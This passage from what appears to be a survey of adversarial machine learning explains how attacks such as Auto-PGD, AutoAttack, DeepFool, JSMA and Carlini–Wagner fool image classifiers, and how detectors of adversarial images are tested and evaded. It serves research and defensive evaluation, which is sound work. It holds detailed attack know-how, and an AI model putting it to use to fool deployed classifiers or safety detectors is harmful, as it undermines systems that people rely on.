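Auto-PGD starts with a step of 2ε, which is enough to move a pixel across its whole allowed range. It can then halve the step at set checkpoints, which in a 100-step run come after steps 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99. It does so if fewer than 75% of the moves since the last checkpoint raised the loss, or if it kept the step size at the last checkpoint and has not improved on its best loss since. After each halving, it returns to the best image so far. On MNIST, with ε = 0.3, the first step is 0.6, and halving it at each of the first six checkpoints brings it below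 0.01 by step 87. The search can therefore explore the whole box early on and refine the best image later. Auto-PGD also uses momentum, and the user chooses only the number of steps.

Croce and Hein tested Auto-PGD on 43 networks trained to resist L-infinity attacks. With the cross-entropy loss, it beat the best of six versions of PGD on 32 of them. Most of the exceptions were defences with gradient masking, where an extremely large fixed step worked best.

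The loss function can also fail. In the earlier example, an image of a 3 has logits of 8 for "3", 5 for "8" and 0 for the other digits. Multiplying every logit by 100 doesn't change the label the classifier gives any image, but it widens the gap between this image's top two logits from 3 to 300. At the precision neural networks normally use, the probability of "3" then rounds to exactly 1. The cross-entropy gradient becomes zero, so PGD has no direction in which to change the image, and a designer could cause this by accident.

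Croce and Hein therefore proposed the difference of logits ratio (DLR):

DLR(x, y) = −(z_y − max_{i≠y} zᵢ) / (z₍₁₎ − z₍₃₎)

The numerator is the correct label's logit minus the largest other logit, and the denominator is the gap between the largest and third-largest logits. In the example, the DLR is −(8 − 5)/(8 − 0) = −0.375, and multiplying the logits by 100 leaves it unchanged. The DLR is positive only when the classifier predicts a wrong label.

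AutoAttack combines four attacks with fixed settings: Auto-PGD with cross-entropy loss; Auto-PGD with a targeted form of the DLR loss; FAB, which looks for the smallest adversarial change; and Square, which uses random search and the classifier's scores instead of gradients. AutoAttack succeeds on an image if any of the four finds an adversarial example within the budget. Croce and Hein ran it on 49 networks without random components. For 48 of them, they measured a lower accuracy than the original paper had reported, and for 13 the difference was more than 10 percentage points.

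Nine of the networks were trained on MNIST, including ones from Atzmon and colleagues and from Taghanaki and colleagues. The table gives the accuracy that remained under attack at an epsilon of 0.3, in per cent:

| Defence | Originally reported | Auto-PGD, cross-entropy | Auto-PGD, DLR | FAB | Square | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mądry and colleagues | 89.62 | 90.57 | 90.57 | 93.69 | 88.56 | 88.50 |
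| Atzmon and colleagues | 97.35 | 99.10 | 94.16 | 95.26 | 90.86 | 90.85 |
| Taghanaki and colleagues | 64.25 | 30.50 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

Changing only the loss function reduced the last defence's robust accuracy from 30.5% to zero. Square, which uses no gradients, was the strongest single attack on eight of the nine MNIST networks and tied for strongest on the ninth. Surviving PGD on MNIST is therefore weak evidence that a network would survive every attack within the budget. This does not refute the conjecture of Mądry and colleagues, which concerned only gradient attacks. Croce and Hein recommend AutoAttack as a minimal test for any new defence, and do not claim that it is the ultimate attack.

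### What happens when there is a detector

AutoAttack counts a wrong label as a success whether or not a detector would reject the image. A tester can run it on the classifier and pass the resulting images to the detector, but this is only a zero-knowledge test, since none of AutoAttack's four attacks is designed to avoid detection. The tester can learn a little more by keeping the image each attack produces for every digit, because FAB stops close to the decision boundary and the others may go well past it.

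Fixed-budget attacks are harder to use when the image must also evade a detector. Bryniarski, Hingun and colleagues (2021), in *Evading Adversarial Example Detection Defenses with Orthogonal Projected Gradient Descent*, explain that these attacks work well because the budget is a simple constraint, and clipping brings any image back within it. No comparable shortcut returns an image to the set that the detector accepts, because a neural network or a statistical test can give that set a very complicated shape. They conclude that automated attacks such as AutoAttack are generally difficult to apply to detectors. They also show that an attack can fool a classifier without evading its detector. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs, FGSM reduced a protected classifier's accuracy to 6%, yet the detector separated the FGSM images from natural ones with an AUC of 0.994.

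Using the whole budget can help the defender. In *Detecting Adversarial Examples*, Schöttle, Schlögl and colleagues (2018) adapted a method for finding hidden messages in pictures. Their detector predicts each pixel from its eight neighbours and flags the image if the weighted differences are too large on average. They set the threshold high enough that no MNIST training image triggered it. Against PGD on an ordinary network, the detector flagged no images at an epsilon of 0.05, 52.9% at 0.1 and all of them at 0.2. A larger perturbation makes it easier to fool the classifier, but it is also easier for this detector to find. An attack that always uses the full budget is therefore a poor test of the detector at 0.3, because an attacker with that budget can use less.

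When Schöttle and colleagues used PGD against an adversarially trained network instead, the detector flagged only 4.7% of the images at a perturbation budget of 0.3. They thought these changes were more uniform across neighbouring pixels and so fitted the predictions better. The percentage covers the whole test set, including altered images that the network still labelled correctly, so it is not the detection rate for successful attacks.

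An attack that does more damage to the classifier is not always harder to detect. Aldahdooh and colleagues compared FGSM and BIM on MNIST at a budget of 80 on the 0 to 255 pixel scale, or about 0.31 on a 0 to 1 scale. A detector called SFAD, which trains extra classifiers on the network's internal features, detected 99.5% of the FGSM images but only 66.5% of the BIM ones. Another detector, which combines dropout with an estimate of how typical the features are, detected 49.0% of the FGSM images and 80.8% of the BIM ones. This second comparison is less controlled, because the researchers retrained the detector for each attack and its false-positive rate also changed.

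Detector researchers still use the older attacks. In *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) generate their test images with FGSM, BIM, PGD and an attack by Carlini and Wagner, all with L2 budgets. Their PGD uses 40 steps and 10 restarts. They also use an attack designed against their own detectors, but not AutoAttack. This omission matters less than it would for most detectors, because they can also prove that the detector must reject many of the adversarial images, however the attacker made them.

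On MNIST, one detector caught every successful BIM image at each tabulated budget, but its false alarms rose steeply with the budget. It wrongly rejected 0.5% of natural digits at an L2 budget of 0.1, 17% at 1.0 and 47% at 2.0. The last budget is close to the mean distortion that Carlini and Wagner's targeted attack needed on their own unprotected network.

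## Attacks that look for the smallest change

An attacker can also turn the problem around. Instead of fixing a budget and maximising the loss, they insist on a wrong label and make the change as small as possible:

minimise ‖x′ − x‖ subject to C(x′) = t and 0 ≤ x′ᵢ ≤ 1

Here C(x′) is the label that the classifier gives the altered image, and t is the target label. An untargeted attack needs only C(x′) ≠ y, where y is the correct label. Attacks that look for the smallest change are called minimum-norm attacks.

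These attacks find a separate distance for each image, so one run gives the classifier's accuracy at every budget. Suppose an attack fools a classifier on five digits, with L2 changes of 0.8, 1.2, 1.5, 2.1 and 2.9. At a budget of 1, the classifier still labels four of the five correctly, so its accuracy under attack is 80%. At a budget of 2, it labels two correctly, and its accuracy is 40%. A fixed-budget attack would need a separate run for each budget. However, *Adversarial Frontiers* (Scionis, Melis and colleagues, 2026) points out that the distance an attack finds is only an upper bound on the true minimum. If a better attack needed a change of only 1.9 on the fourth digit, the accuracy at a budget of 2 would fall to 20%.

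### L-BFGS and the weighted objective

Since the label gives no gradient to follow, Szegedy and colleagues replaced the condition on the label with a loss term:

minimise c·‖r‖ + L(x + r, t), keeping every pixel between 0 and 1

Here r is the change to the image, L is the cross-entropy loss for the target label, and c is the weight on distance. With a very large c, the best solution leaves the image unchanged, and with a very small c, it moves the image far from the original because distance has little weight. The attacker solves the problem for several values of c to find the largest one that still produces the target label. Szegedy and colleagues write that they look for the smallest such c, which would make sense if c multiplied the loss instead, as it does in some later attacks.

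The attack is named after L-BFGS, the standard optimisation method it uses for each value of c. L-BFGS estimates a function's curvature from its recent gradients. The attack would find the exact nearest adversarial example if the loss were convex (bowl-shaped), but a neural network's loss is not, so the result is approximate.

On MNIST, the attack needed an average L2 change of about 1.6 for a network with two hidden layers of 100 units and 1.7 for a linear classifier. A linear classifier trained to keep its weights very small needed 3.9, but it misclassified 20% of the ordinary test digits.

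The main drawback was speed. Goodfellow and colleagues noted that the optimisation was too expensive to run repeatedly during training.

### DeepFool

*DeepFool* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) uses geometry instead of searching for c. In the three-pixel example from the section on fixed budgets, the classifier has weights w = (0.5, −0.2, 0.1) and gives the image (0.4, 0.5, 0.6) a score of 0.12. The boundary where the score is zero is flat.

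A change r alters the score by w·r. For a given L2 length, this product is largest when r points straight along the weights, where its size is ‖w‖₂‖r‖₂. The shortest change that cancels a score f(x) is therefore

r = −f(x)·w / ‖w‖₂², with length |f(x)| / ‖w‖₂

The weights have length √(0.25 + 0.04 + 0.01) = 0.548, so the distance to the boundary is 0.12 / 0.548, or about 0.22. The change itself is −0.4 times the weights, which is (−0.20, +0.08, −0.04). Each pixel moves in proportion to its weight, whereas FGSM moves them all equally. The smallest change depends on the norm:

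| Norm to minimise | Change to the three pixels | L0 | L2 | L-infinity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L0 | (−0.24, 0, 0) | 1 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| L2 | (−0.20, +0.08, −0.04) | 3 | 0.22 | 0.20 |
| L-infinity | (−0.15, +0.15, −0.15) | 3 | 0.26 | 0.15 |

A neural network's boundary is curved. DeepFool treats it as flat near the current image, using the gradient in place of the weights, and moves the image to where that flat boundary would be. It then recalculates the gradient and repeats until the label changes. The steps can end exactly on the boundary, so Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues multiply the total change by 1.02 to push the image just across.

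DeepFool estimates the distance from an image to each of the nine boundaries between its original label and another digit. For each wrong digit, it divides the gap between that digit's logit and the original label's by the length of the gap's gradient. Suppose an image of a 3 has logits of 8 for "3", 5 for "8" and 0 for "7". The gap is 3 for "8" and 8 for "7". If the gradients of these gaps have lengths 1.5 and 5, the estimated distances are 2 and 1.6, so DeepFool steps towards "7", even though "8" has the higher logit.

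The *Technical Report on the CleverHans v2.1.0 Adversarial Examples Library* (2016), which documents a widely used collection of attack software, says that DeepFool works only as an untargeted attack because it chooses the wrong label itself. DeepFool takes whichever step looks shortest at the time, so it isn't guaranteed to find the nearest adversarial example. The published algorithm leaves out the pixel limits, so on MNIST a step can push a black pixel below the minimum allowed value.

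Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues tested DeepFool on LeNet, a small convolutional network, trained on MNIST. On average, DeepFool's change had 20% of the L2 length of the image, compared with 25% for L-BFGS and 100% for FGSM. On a 2015 laptop, DeepFool took 0.11 seconds per digit, L-BFGS more than 4 seconds and FGSM 0.02 seconds. The comparison disadvantages FGSM, which is not designed to minimise L2 distance and had to use one epsilon for every digit, large enough to fool the network on 90% of them. DeepFool could stop early on digits that needed only a small change.

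### JSMA and the saliency map

The Jacobian-based saliency map attack (JSMA) tries to change as few pixels as possible. Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues designed it as a targeted attack in *The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings* (2015). The attack first calculates the derivative of each of the ten logits with respect to each of the 784 pixels. These 7,840 derivatives form a table called the Jacobian.

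The attack uses the Jacobian to score pixels by how much they would help if brightened, and this set of scores is the saliency map. A useful pixel raises the target's logit and lowers the others in total. Few single pixels do both, so JSMA scores pairs. For pixels p and q, let

α = the sum of ∂z_t/∂xᵢ over the two pixels
β = the sum of ∂zⱼ/∂xᵢ over the two pixels and the nine other digits j

If α is positive and β is negative, the pair scores α·|β|. Otherwise it scores zero.

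Papernot and colleagues give an example in which one pixel has a derivative of 5 for the target and 0.1 for the other digits combined. Another pixel has −0.5 for the target and −6 for the others. Neither qualifies on its own, because increasing the first slightly raises the other digits' combined output and increasing the second slightly lowers the target's. Together, their derivatives sum to α = 4.5 for the target and β = −5.9 for the others, so the pair scores about 26.6. An MNIST image has 306,936 pairs, which a computer can check quickly. Carlini and Wagner found the same search impractical on ImageNet photographs, where each step would have to compare about 2³⁶ pairs.

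JSMA turns the best pair of pixels fully white, removes both from the search and recalculates the Jacobian. It stops when the classifier outputs the target label, when the attack has changed the maximum number of pixels, or when no pixels remain in the search. Papernot and colleagues set the maximum at 14.5% of the image, which allows the attack to change 112 pixels over 56 rounds.

"The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings" tested its attack 270,000 times, altering 30,000 digits towards each of their nine wrong labels. The attack succeeded 97.1% of the time and took under a second per image. Successful attacks changed an average of 32 pixels. The labels "1" and "7" were the hardest to produce, perhaps because the attack can only add ink and these digits have little. A version that removed ink instead succeeded only 64.7% of the time.

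The changes are easy to see. If all 32 pixels start black, the L2 change is √32, or about 5.7, and the L-infinity change is 1. In an online test, participants correctly named 95% of unaltered digits and 90% of altered digits when the attack had changed no more than about 14% of the pixels. The researchers did not ask them whether the images looked tampered with.

A detector might find JSMA images easily. Papernot and colleagues found that the squared differences between neighbouring pixels always added up to more in their adversarial digits than in natural ones, though they warned that this might not hold in other settings. But a detector trained on FGSM or PGD images may miss JSMA images. FGSM and PGD make small changes across much of the image, so the detector may have learned to detect faint grey texture, and JSMA leaves most of the background perfectly black. Likewise, a detector that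 learned to spot isolated white pixels may miss an image with only faint changes.

JSMA can also overlook useful pixels. Carlini and Wagner describe a pixel that would raise the target's logit by 10 and the least likely digit's logit by 15. The attack rejects it, even though the classifier would still not choose the least likely digit. Later variants in *Maximal Jacobian-based Saliency Map Attack* (2018) drop the fixed target or relax the search in other ways.

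### The Carlini–Wagner attack

Carlini and Wagner returned to the weighted objective, with a different loss and a different way of respecting the pixel limits. Their L2 attack solves

minimise ‖x′ − x‖₂² + c·ℓ(x′)

ℓ(x′) = max( max_{i≠t} zᵢ − z_t, −κ )

The constant c now multiplies the loss. The difference inside the brackets is the largest logit among the other digits minus the target's logit, so it is positive while the attack is failing and negative once the target's logit is the largest. The parameter κ (kappa) sets how far above the other logits the attacker wants the target's logit to be.

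Suppose the target is "8" for the image with logits of 8 for "3", 5 for "8" and 0 for the rest. With κ = 0, the loss is max(8 − 5, 0) = 3. If the attack alters the image until the logits are 6 for "3" and 6.5 for "8", the difference is −0.5, but the loss cannot go below 0, so the attack can then improve only by making the change smaller. With κ = 2, the loss at those logits is −0.5 and can keep falling until "8" leads by 2.

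#### Choosing c

To see what c does, suppose that each unit of L2 change narrows the gap between "3" and "8" by 2. The image then reaches the boundary at a distance of 1.5. With κ = 0, the objective at distance d is

d² + c(3 − 2d)

until the gap closes, and it is lowest at d = c. If c is 1, the attack settles at a distance of 1, where "3" still leads by 1, and it fails. It first reaches the boundary when c is 1.5.

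A larger c would do no harm in this simplified case, but in a real network it makes the early steps reduce the loss by the quickest route, and the image often ends up further from the original than necessary. On MNIST, Carlini and Wagner found that the attack rarely succeeded when c was below 0.1. When c was above 1, it always succeeded, but with larger changes.

They therefore use a binary search, raising c after a failure and lowering it after a success. To compare loss functions, they ran 20 rounds of the search with 10,000 optimisation steps in each. In 70% of cases, the smallest successful c gave a distance within 5% of the best found for any c, and in 98% of cases it gave a distance within 30%.

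#### Why the attack uses logits

The attack could compare probabilities instead of logits, and the label would change at the same place. But a probability close to 0 barely changes when the image does. In the example above, "7" has a logit of 0 and a probability of about 0.03%. Raising its logit by a small amount s adds only about 0.0003s to the probability. If the probability were 50%, the same rise would add 0.25s, nearly 800 times as much.

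No single value of c, the weight on the loss, works throughout the attack. Near the natural image, c must be huge for the loss to outweigh the distance term, but near the boundary the same c makes the distance term almost irrelevant. For one loss based on probabilities, Carlini and Wagner measured an average gradient of 2⁻²⁰ near the natural image and 2⁻¹ at the closest adversarial example. Logits change much more evenly between these two points.

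Carlini and Wagner tested seven loss functions on MNIST. When the target class was chosen at random, the loss based on the difference between logits produced an adversarial example every time, while the same loss computed on probabilities did so only 44% of the time. With the hardest target for each image, the success rate of the probability-based loss fell to 18%.

The problem also explains why defensive distillation had seemed so effective. Its training made the logits roughly 100 times larger, so the gradients rounded to zero, as in the earlier PGD example with scaled logits. According to Carlini and Wagner, this is why L-BFGS and DeepFool failed on distilled networks. For random targets, their own L2 attack needed a mean change of 2.2 on a distilled network, compared with 1.76 on an ordinary one.

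#### Keeping the pixels in range

Clipping the pixels to the valid range after every step interferes with optimisers that carry momentum from one step to the next. If the objective does the clipping instead, the gradient of a pixel that goes well beyond its limit becomes zero, and the optimiser may never bring the pixel back.

Carlini and Wagner replace each pixel with a new variable wᵢ that can take any value:

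x′ᵢ = ½(tanh(wᵢ) + 1)

The function tanh lies between −1 and 1, so the pixel always lies between 0 and 1. A wᵢ of 0 gives a mid-grey pixel of 0.5, and a wᵢ of 2 gives 0.98. A perfectly black pixel would need an infinitely negative wᵢ, which would be awkward on MNIST, so they stretch the range very slightly. Because tanh enforces these limits, they can use Adam, a common optimiser that adapts its step size but has no built-in way to handle limits. Afterwards they round each pixel to one of the 256 levels that an image file can store. Rounding can undo a very small change, so when it does, they adjust single pixels until the attack works again.

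#### High-confidence examples

With κ = 0, the attack stops with the target label barely ahead. Carlini and Wagner call the result a low-confidence adversarial example. A larger κ produces a high-confidence example but requires more distortion. In the simplified case above, a lead of 2 would require a distance of 2.5 instead of 1.5.

High-confidence examples are more likely to fool another model. Carlini and Wagner trained two MNIST networks on separate halves of the training data, attacked one of them and tried the images on the other. The success rate rose steadily with the confidence parameter κ and came close to 100% at κ = 20. When the second network used defensive distillation, reaching that rate required κ = 40.

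The choice of κ also affects detection. A low-confidence example is close to the decision boundary, so slight blurring or random noise may change its label again, and some detectors test for this. A high-confidence example may keep its wrong label after the same blurring or noise, though its larger perturbation could make it detectable in another way. A detection rate for the Carlini–Wagner attack is therefore incomplete without the value of κ.

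#### The L0 and L-infinity versions

The L0 version starts with every pixel free to change and runs the L2 attack repeatedly. After each run, it multiplies the change in each pixel by the gradient of the loss at that pixel to estimate how much the pixel contributed. It then returns the least useful pixel to its original value and keeps it fixed. The attack ends when the remaining pixels are too few to produce the target label. JSMA works in the opposite direction, starting with no pixels and adding them.

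The L-infinity norm is hard to minimise with gradient methods because it depends only on the largest change to any pixel. Reducing that change can make another pixel's change the largest, and the optimiser may alternate between the two. Carlini and Wagner instead penalise every change larger than a threshold τ. They start with τ = 1 and lower it by 10% each time the attack succeeds with every change below τ.

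Carlini and Wagner advise defenders to concentrate on the L2 attack, arguing that a defence that stops it will also stop the other two. This may be reasonable for a classifier that has to give the right label, but it is less safe for a detector, which could recognise the faint changes of the L2 attack and miss an image with ten bright pixels added.

### How the attacks compare

Carlini and Wagner ran their attacks and the earlier ones on the first 1,000 MNIST test images, without a detector. The table gives the mean size of the successful changes. For each image, "easiest" is the wrong label that took the smallest change, and "hardest" is the one that took the largest. DeepFool appears only under "easiest" because it is untargeted.

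| Attack | Measure | Easiest label | Random label | Hardest label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini–Wagner L0 | Pixels changed | 8.5 | 16 | 33 |
| JSMA, using logits | Pixels changed | 20 | 56 | 180 |
| Carlini–Wagner L2 | L2 | 1.36 | 1.76 | 2.60 |
| DeepFool | L2 | 2.11 | – | – |
| Carlini–Wagner L-infinity | L-infinity | 0.13 | 0.16 | 0.23 |
| BIM | L-infinity | 0.14 | 0.19 | 0.26 |
| FGSM | L-infinity | 0.22 | 0.26 | None found |

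Nearly all the attacks succeeded on every image, but JSMA succeeded on 98% for the hardest labels and FGSM on only 42% for random ones. Carlini and Wagner's new attacks had a clear advantage in L0 and L2, but BIM came close in L-infinity with far less computation. They estimated that their L2 and L-infinity attacks were typically 10 to 100 times slower than earlier ones.

Later attacks needed less computation. One of them, DDN, controls the length of the change separately from its direction, so it does not need to search for c. In *Decoupling Direction and Norm for Efficient Gradient-Based L2 Adversarial Attacks and Defenses* (2018), DDN came within 5% of the Carlini–Wagner distance on MNIST in 100 iterations, compared with 54,007 for the Carlini–Wagner attack.

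Such comparisons depend heavily on the settings. *AttackBench* (2024) criticises papers on new attacks for using different settings and numbers of passes through the network, which can unfairly favour one attack. It introduced a benchmark that sets the same limit on passes for every attack. By 2025 the benchmark covered 102 attacks on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, and DDN was among the best, according to *Evaluating the Evaluators* (2025). The results also varied with the software library, and some implementations crashed under certain conditions. Two detector papers that report results for DeepFool may therefore have tested on adversarial images of different quality.

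Scionis and colleagues combine attacks from a pool of seven minimum-norm attacks, which includes DDN but not L-BFGS, DeepFool, JSMA or the Carlini–Wagner attack. Their L2 combination uses three of the seven, excluding DDN. With at most 4,000 passes per image, it matched or beat AutoAttack on 12 of 13 defences across the whole range of budgets. They did not test on MNIST or against detectors, but the result suggests that the older attacks are no longer the best way to measure distance to the boundary. Papers on detectors still often use these older attacks.

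The table below covers the attacks described so far. The traces are tendencies that follow mostly from how each attack changes the pixels, and a detector may miss them. "Gradients" means the attacker needs either the classifier's parameters or a substitute model to calculate gradients.

| Attack | Norm | What it optimises | Access | Cost per image | Likely trace |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | L-infinity | Loss, in one linear step | Gradients | One gradient | Equal shifts in almost every pixel that can move |
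| BIM, with or without momentum | L-infinity | Loss within a budget | Gradients | Tens of steps | Changes across the image, many at the limit |
| PGD and Auto-PGD | L-infinity or L2 | Loss within a budget | Gradients | Tens to hundreds of steps per start | Changes across the image that use most of the budget |
| FAB | L-infinity or L2 | Distance to the boundary | Gradients | Many steps | Image close to the boundary |
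| Square | L-infinity or L2 | Difference between scores, by random search | Scores only | Up to thousands of queries | Square patches of changed pixels |
| L-BFGS | L2 | Distance plus cross-entropy | Gradients | Seconds on a 2015 laptop | Faint, uneven changes |
| DeepFool | Usually L2 | Distance to a flat estimate of the boundary | Gradients of every logit | About 0.1 seconds on a 2015 laptop | Faint changes, with the image just across the boundary |
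| JSMA | L0 | Saliency score of pixel pairs | Gradients of every logit | Under a second in the original tests | Isolated white pixels |
| Carlini–Wagner L2 | L2 | Squared distance plus logit difference | Gradients of the logits | Thousands of steps, repeated for each c | Faint changes, with confidence set by κ |
| Carlini–Wagner L0 | L0 | Number of pixels, through repeated L2 attacks | Gradients of the logits | Similar to the L2 version on MNIST | A few heavily changed pixels |
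| Carlini–Wagner L-infinity | L-infinity | Changes above a falling threshold, plus logit difference | Gradients of the logits | Similar to the L2 version | Many changes of similar, small size |

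## Zero knowledge: testing a detector with attacks that ignore it

The easiest attacker for a detector to face is one who does not know that the detector exists. To simulate this attacker, the tester starts with natural images that the classifier labels correctly, because misclassified images need no attack, and runs an ordinary attack on the unprotected classifier. The tester then runs the detector on the successful adversarial examples and on natural images, and counts how many of each the detector flags.

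Passing this test is harder to interpret than failing it. An image can have many adversarial examples near it, and an attack returns only one. Which one it returns depends on the attack's norm, loss function and stopping point. A high detection rate shows that the examples this attack returns differ measurably from natural images. Other adversarial examples nearby may not differ in that way, and an attack that ignores the detector does not search for them.

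The choice of attack can therefore decide the result even when nobody is trying to evade the detector. When Carlini and Wagner re-tested ten detectors in 2017, they used their own L2 attack, aimed at a chosen wrong label. Some of the designers had relied on FGSM and JSMA. Before trying to evade any of the detectors, Carlini and Wagner judged six of the ten significantly less effective than people had believed. They rebuilt seven of the ten because the designers had not released their code, so some of the difference may come from the rebuilding. Eight of the designs appear below, and a later section covers the other two, which analyse the pixels for patterns peculiar to MNIST.

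### Detectors that learn from adversarial examples

Grosse and colleagues gave the classifier an extra class. As Carlini and Wagner describe it, the method has four steps:

1. Train an ordinary classifier on the ten digits.
2. Attack it to make an adversarial version of every training image.
3. Add these images to the training set under an eleventh label, "adversarial".
4. Train a new classifier on the enlarged set.

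The system rejects any input that receives the eleventh label. Gong and colleagues used almost the same method but did not change the original classifier. They trained a separate network on the natural and adversarial images to tell the two apart.

In Carlini and Wagner's tests on MNIST, both designs caught nearly all FGSM and JSMA images. When trained on examples from the Carlini–Wagner attack, the classifier with the extra class caught 98.5% of new adversarial images from that attack, and the separate network caught 98%. The classifier with the extra class gave the right digit to half of the 1.5% it failed to reject, so it gave a wrong digit to fewer than one image in a hundred. Both designs could also catch targeted examples after training on untargeted ones.

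These are the best results in the re-test, but the attacker used the same method that had produced the training examples, so the detectors were not tested on an unfamiliar kind of attack. Carlini and Wagner also give no false-positive rate for the MNIST figures, although they tell other researchers to report one. They give one for CIFAR-10, where catching 70% of the attacks meant rejecting 40% of the natural images.

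Metzen and colleagues trained their detection network on the values in an intermediate layer of the classifier instead of on the pixels. They claimed robustness only on CIFAR-10, where they used a ResNet, a deep convolutional network built from repeated blocks. Carlini and Wagner attached the detector to the output of the first block and confirmed that it caught 99% of FGSM and JSMA images. Against the Carlini–Wagner attack, the best version they could train caught 81% and wrongly flagged 28% of natural images.

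They attributed the earlier, better result to the weakness of the simpler attacks. But they found the detector very hard to train, and the outcome changed with the optimiser, the settings and the starting weights. Better training might have narrowed the gap.

Li and Li built a cascade, a series of simple classifiers that each examine one convolutional layer. Each stage applies principal component analysis (PCA) to the layer's values, which rewrites them as uncorrelated components ordered by how much they vary. A linear classifier then tests whether those components look natural. The cascade accepts an image only if every stage accepts it.

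This arrangement needs stages that almost never reject a natural image, because every stage adds its own false alarms. In Li and Li's tests on ImageNet photographs, the first stage caught 80% of L-BFGS examples with no false alarms. When Carlini and Wagner trained and tested it with their own attack on MNIST, it caught 62% of the adversarial examples and wrongly rejected 37% of natural digits. Five independent stages with that false alarm rate would reject about 90% of natural digits (1 − 0.63⁵), and the full cascade was measured to reject 92%. The dataset and the network also differed between the two tests, so the change of attack may not explain all of the decline.

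### Testing a whole set of images

Grosse and colleagues also proposed a test for an easier problem. The defender has one set of images known to be natural and a second set that is either entirely natural or entirely adversarial, and only has to decide which.

The test uses the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), which compares how similar images are within each set with how similar they are across the two sets:

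MMD² = mean k(x, x′) + mean k(y, y′) − 2 · mean k(x, y)

Here x and x′ come from the first set, y and y′ come from the second, and k measures the similarity of two images, from near 0 for very different images to 1 for identical ones. If the average similarity is 0.30 within the first set, 0.32 within the second and 0.29 between the two, then MMD² is 0.30 + 0.32 − 2 × 0.29 = 0.04.

Even two natural sets will differ a little by chance. To judge whether 0.04 is too much, the defender pools the images, then repeatedly shuffles them into two new sets and recalculates the discrepancy. If fewer than 5% of the shuffles give a discrepancy of 0.04 or more, the defender concludes that the second set is adversarial.

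Carlini and Wagner found that the MMD test missed a set of 100 adversarial images on MNIST and a set of 10,000 on CIFAR-10. Since MMD is one of the most powerful tests of its kind, they argued that statistical tests would not detect adversarial examples without significant modification.

This conclusion is slightly broader than the result supports. A test can miss a difference that exists, and MMD's sensitivity depends on the similarity measure and on what the defender compares. Another detector in the same study did separate these adversarial digits from natural ones by comparing features from inside the network.

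### Kernel density

That detector comes from Feinman, Curtin and colleagues (2017), in *Detecting Adversarial Samples from Artifacts*. They reasoned that an adversarial 3 that the classifier labels "8" should still look unusual beside genuine 8s. Their detector makes the comparison in the network's last hidden layer, whose outputs the network combines to produce the logits. If φ(x) is the list of those outputs for image x, and X_t is the set of training images with the label t that the classifier gave x, the score is

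K(x) = (1/|X_t|) · Σ exp(−‖φ(x) − φ(s)‖² / σ²), summed over every s in X_t

A training image close to x adds almost 1 to the sum, and a distant one adds almost nothing. A low sum therefore means that x has few near neighbours among the training images that share its label, and the detector rejects x.

The bandwidth σ sets how quickly a training image's contribution fades with distance. If σ is too small, the score drops to almost nothing in the gaps between training images, and if it is too large, almost all images get similar scores. Feinman and colleagues suggest choosing the value that makes the training data most probable.

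Carlini and Wagner print this formula without the minus sign, which would reverse its meaning. With σ = 1, a training image at distance 1 should contribute 0.37 and one at distance 2 should contribute 0.018, but without the minus sign they would contribute 2.7 and 55. The most distant training images would dominate the score, and a rule that rejects low scores would reject the most typical digits. The omission is almost certainly a misprint, because Feinman and colleagues include the minus sign in their definition and Carlini and Wagner describe the score as a likelihood. Feinman and colleagues' final formula leaves out the division by |X_t|, which slightly raises the scores for digits with more training images.

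Carlini and Wagner report that the detector works against their attack on MNIST, though they don't give a rate. It failed completely on CIFAR-10, where the adversarial image had a higher density than the original in 80% of cases, so it looked more typical of its wrong label than the original did of its right one.

Feinman and colleagues had found the opposite on CIFAR-10, where 92.4% of images from the Carlini–Wagner attack had a lower density than the originals. Both papers use the same name for the attack, but Feinman and colleagues used the L0 version, and their images had a mean L2 change of 2.70. Carlini and Wagner used the L2 version, which needed a mean change of only 0.17 on their own unprotected CIFAR-10 network. The networks also differed, but papers that report a detection rate "against Carlini–Wagner" should state the attack's version and distortion.

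### Dropout uncertainty

Feinman and colleagues also proposed the dropout detector. Dropout is normally a training technique, but they leave it on afterwards and run each image through the network 50 times, switching off different random units each time. If pₜ is the list of ten probabilities from run t, and there are T runs, the uncertainty is

U(x) = (1/T) Σ ‖pₜ‖² − ‖(1/T) Σ pₜ‖²

This is the variance of each digit's probability, summed over the ten digits. Feinman and colleagues average over the digits instead, which only changes the scale. If every run gives 3 a probability of 1, both terms equal 1 and the uncertainty is 0. If half the runs give 3 a probability of 1 and the other half give 8 a probability of 1, the average probabilities of 3 and 8 are both 0.5, the second term falls to 0.5, and the uncertainty is 0.5.

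Carlini and Wagner used 30 runs and a strict threshold of 0.02. If 29 runs classified an image as a "3" with full confidence and one classified it as an "8" with full confidence, the uncertainty would be 0.064. At the 0.02 threshold, the detector caught 96% of FGSM and JSMA images on MNIST and flagged fewer than 1% of natural ones. It caught 75% of images from the Carlini–Wagner attack, although that attacker knew no more about the detector than one using FGSM or JSMA. On CIFAR-10, the detector caught 95% of images from the same attack, which surprised Carlini and Wagner.

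An even smaller change to the attack can have a similar effect. Feinman and colleagues ran BIM in two ways. One version stopped as soon as the classifier gave a wrong label, and the other continued for a fixed number of steps, well past that point. They then combined density and uncertainty in a logistic regression, which gives each measure a weight and adds them up. The table shows their MNIST results:

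| Attack | Mean L2 change | Uncertainty above the original's | Density below the original's | AUC of the combined detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 6.22 | 92.2% | 95.6% | 0.906 |
| BIM, stopping at the first wrong label | 2.62 | 99.2% | 98.0% | 0.972 |
| BIM, continuing past it | 5.37 | 60.7% | 90.5% | 0.821 |
| JSMA | 5.00 | 98.7% | 98.5% | 0.981 |
| Carlini–Wagner L0 | 4.71 | 98.5% | 98.4% | 0.979 |

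Continuing the attack lowered the AUC from 0.972 to 0.821, even though it doubled the distortion. This is probably because the first version leaves the image on the decision boundary, where switching off a few units can change the label, while the second pushes it far into the region of the wrong digit, where the runs mostly agree. When Feinman and colleagues followed single images through the attack, the density for the original digit fell and the density for the wrong digit rose, and the two usually crossed at about the step where the label changed.

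On CIFAR-10, however, the longer attack was easier to detect, with an AUC of 0.954 against 0.811 for the version that stopped early. It raised the uncertainty of only 4% of images, so the dropout measure alone would have failed, but it lowered the density of 98.8%.

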